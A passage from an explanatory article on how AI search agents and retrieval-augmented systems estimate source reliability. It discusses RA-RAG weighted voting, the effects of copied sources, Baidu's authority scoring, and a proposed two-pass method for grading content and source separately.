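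Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea for language models in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. In their system, RA-RAG, the model answers a question several times, using one source's documents each time, and the system then takes a weighted vote on the answers. To set the weights, it first runs 200 test questions, weighting every source equally. It then reweights each source by how often its answers match the winning ones, recalculates the vote and repeats.

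RA-RAG gives each source a weight of *Nr* − 1, where *N* is normally the number of sources and *r* is the source's estimated reliability. One test question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Of six simulated sources, two answered November 2018, one answered November 2017 and three had no answer. A simple majority vote would choose 2018, which is wrong. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two sources that answered 2018 at 0.26 and 0.32, and that of the one that answered 2017 at 0.89. With *N* = 6, their weights are 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34, so 2017 wins by 4.34 to 1.48.

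These weights are only an approximation. In the first row of the voting table, which has three sources, the strong source would get a weight of 1.7 and each weaker one 1.1. The two weaker sources would outvote the strong one by 2.2 to 1.7, although the strong source is more likely to be right when a question has two possible answers.

Asking every source separately would take many model calls, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source, works down the list, and stops when four have given relevant answers. With 1,000 simulated sources, this reduced model calls per question from 1,000 to about 9, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy was 68.9% when the four most reliable sources were used without checking whether they had anything relevant.

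Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an X account from articles found through Google News.

| | Claims checked | Estimated reliability | Actual share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| X account | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 |

The politicians were an easy test because PolitiFact had already checked all their claims, and the search could well have returned those checks or reports about them. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised subjects have too few sources to compare. The neurologist's blog post about the magnesium trial may be the only page that mentions the duplicated patients, and if so, an agent can't assess the claim by taking a vote among sources.

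Copying does more damage here than in a single vote because it also corrupts the reliability estimates. Suppose two sites answer ten yes-or-no questions correctly. A third site gets four wrong, and two more sites copy it. In the first round, the three matching sites outvote the accurate pair on those four questions, so their wrong answers are accepted. The three sites then appear to be right ten times out of ten, and the accurate sites only six. With five sources, RA-RAG's weights become 4 for each of the three and 2 for each accurate site, so the wrong answers win the next vote 12 to 4 and stay accepted.

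Dong and colleagues knew that sites copy from one another but had no way to detect it across billions of sources. Outside information makes the loop easier to break. If the developer already knows the answers to the four disputed questions, the copied site's score drops to 6 out of 10 and the honest sites' scores rise to 10. When Dong and colleagues started from known facts in Freebase, a public database, the average squared error in their probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Many of the test answers also came from Freebase, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is.

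### Better information about each source

An agent could also receive reliability information from outside. NewsGuard's browser extension shows ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, but the reader sees them only after the model has chosen its sources and written the answer. The reader may then distrust a poorly rated site, but can't tell from the rating whether a better page was available, and an unrated blog has no label. Giving the agent the same information before it chooses sources should help more, since the models in Guan's experiment did use the villagers' track records.

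A fixed rating is still the same for every question. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system, developed with the Chinese company Baidu, that is designed to fix this. The system's older authority score depends only on the type of site: 3 for government, 2 for companies, 1 for verified individuals and 0 for everyone else. For a question about how often someone can take ibuprofen, that score ranks the Beijing Municipal Health Commission above a physician, although both are suitable sources.

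In the new system, an individual's page can pass the source test if the author's field fully matches the question's, based on a list of 29 fields, and the author's profile looks reliable. The physician's page could therefore pass for a question about ibuprofen but fail for one about mortgages. The profile includes credentials, past publications and audience size, though audience size measures popularity more than accuracy.

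However, government and company sites normally pass the source test without any check of whether they suit the question. If the question is whether magnesium prevents migraines, a supplement company's website would pass automatically, while a neurologist would have to be judged suitable. The test therefore depends on the question mainly for individuals, and not for companies that sell a related product.

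The system also grades whether the information is still current and whether outside evidence supports the page's claims. It takes the lowest of the three grades as the page's overall grade, so a good source can't make up for a contradicted claim. This rule would probably reject the supplement company's page if the check found evidence against it. But it can also discard good evidence. If an unknown account posted a correct counterexample to a conjecture, the page would fail because of its source, even though anyone could confirm the counterexample with arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues report that their upgrades improved the material given to the model and the final answers in online tests.

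An agent sometimes needs a clearer page more than a better credibility rating. When *DRNoise* replaced one set of true records with a report that stated the answer directly, GPT-5.4 solved 63 of the 100 tasks instead of 12. It still gave the false answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it could solve without the false summary. Publishing a plain correction therefore helps search agents as well as people, but agents still need to check their sources.

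### Grading content and source in two passes

The experiments with swapped labels suggest hiding the source while the agent judges the text. NATO's Admiralty code already asks officers for separate grades, though many let one influence the other. A language model can keep them apart more strictly, because each grade can come from a separate call that never sees the other:

1. One call reads the page without its address, outlet or author and grades the evidence.
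2. Another sees only the source and what others have found out about it, and estimates how likely it is to publish a fake or a serious mistake.
3. The agent combines the two results.

The third step shouldn't be an average. In the earlier example of the leaked memo, the first call would estimate how often a genuine memo would reach the outlet if the company had hidden the trial (40%) and if it hadn't (2%). The second would estimate *f*, the share of cases in which the outlet would publish a convincing fake instead:

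likelihood ratio = (0.40 + *f*) / (0.02 + *f*)

For a claim that starts at 10%, an *f* of 5% gives a probability of 42%, between the earlier figures for the strong outlet (60%) and the fringe one (18%). *f* is close to zero regardless of the outlet when the agent can check the evidence, as with the patients whom the trial counted twice. When a page offers no evidence, as on the hospital's website, there is nothing for the first call to grade, so the answer depends on the source's record.

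Song and colleagues tested something close to the first call. Their judge saw search results without web addresses or source names and decided which of the user's requirements each one met. It agreed with human annotators (0.65 to 0.75) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.67 to 0.72). This shows that a model can grade text without knowing the source, but the judge was checking things like whether a hotel had a pool, not whether a claim was true. RA-RAG resembles the other two steps, since it estimates each source's reliability separately and weights the answers accordingly. Neither experiment measured whether hiding the source makes a model better at recognising true claims.

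Hiding the label completely is difficult. GPT-4o could sometimes identify an article's political leaning from the text alone, and a model may recognise a well-known article from its training data. Removing too much also causes problems, because the agent needs a trial's registration number to look up the plan and needs to see which pages cite which to find copies. Replacing names with neutral tags such as "Source 4" would keep those links visible while hiding the reputation.

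Each call also has weaknesses that separation won't fix. Models' estimates tend to shift too much in response to evidence, so a developer would have to correct the first call's figures against claims with known answers. Models also have too little information about many outlets, so the second call should look the source up rather than rely on memory.

The procedure would also add a lot of work. In the earlier example of 15 important pages from 10 unfamiliar outlets, it would add 25 grades to the about 60 visits that lateral reading takes. The agent would have to open the pages it grades. In Sharma and Suchdev's study, the Anthropic agent wrote all 18 of its reports from search results without opening any pages.

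To save money, a developer might grade the sources first and open only the best, as RA-RAG does. But then the neurologist's blog would probably never reach the content grader, the step most likely to detect its value. Reserving a few of the 15 places for low-rated pages that mention specific evidence, such as a data file or a calculation, would reduce that risk at little cost.

A fair test would compare the two-pass procedure with a single prompt allowed the same number of searches and page visits, and score both on whether their conclusions were true. The pages would have to include sound claims from unknown specialists and false ones from respected outlets. Otherwise, an agent that trusted the most famous name could get a perfect score.
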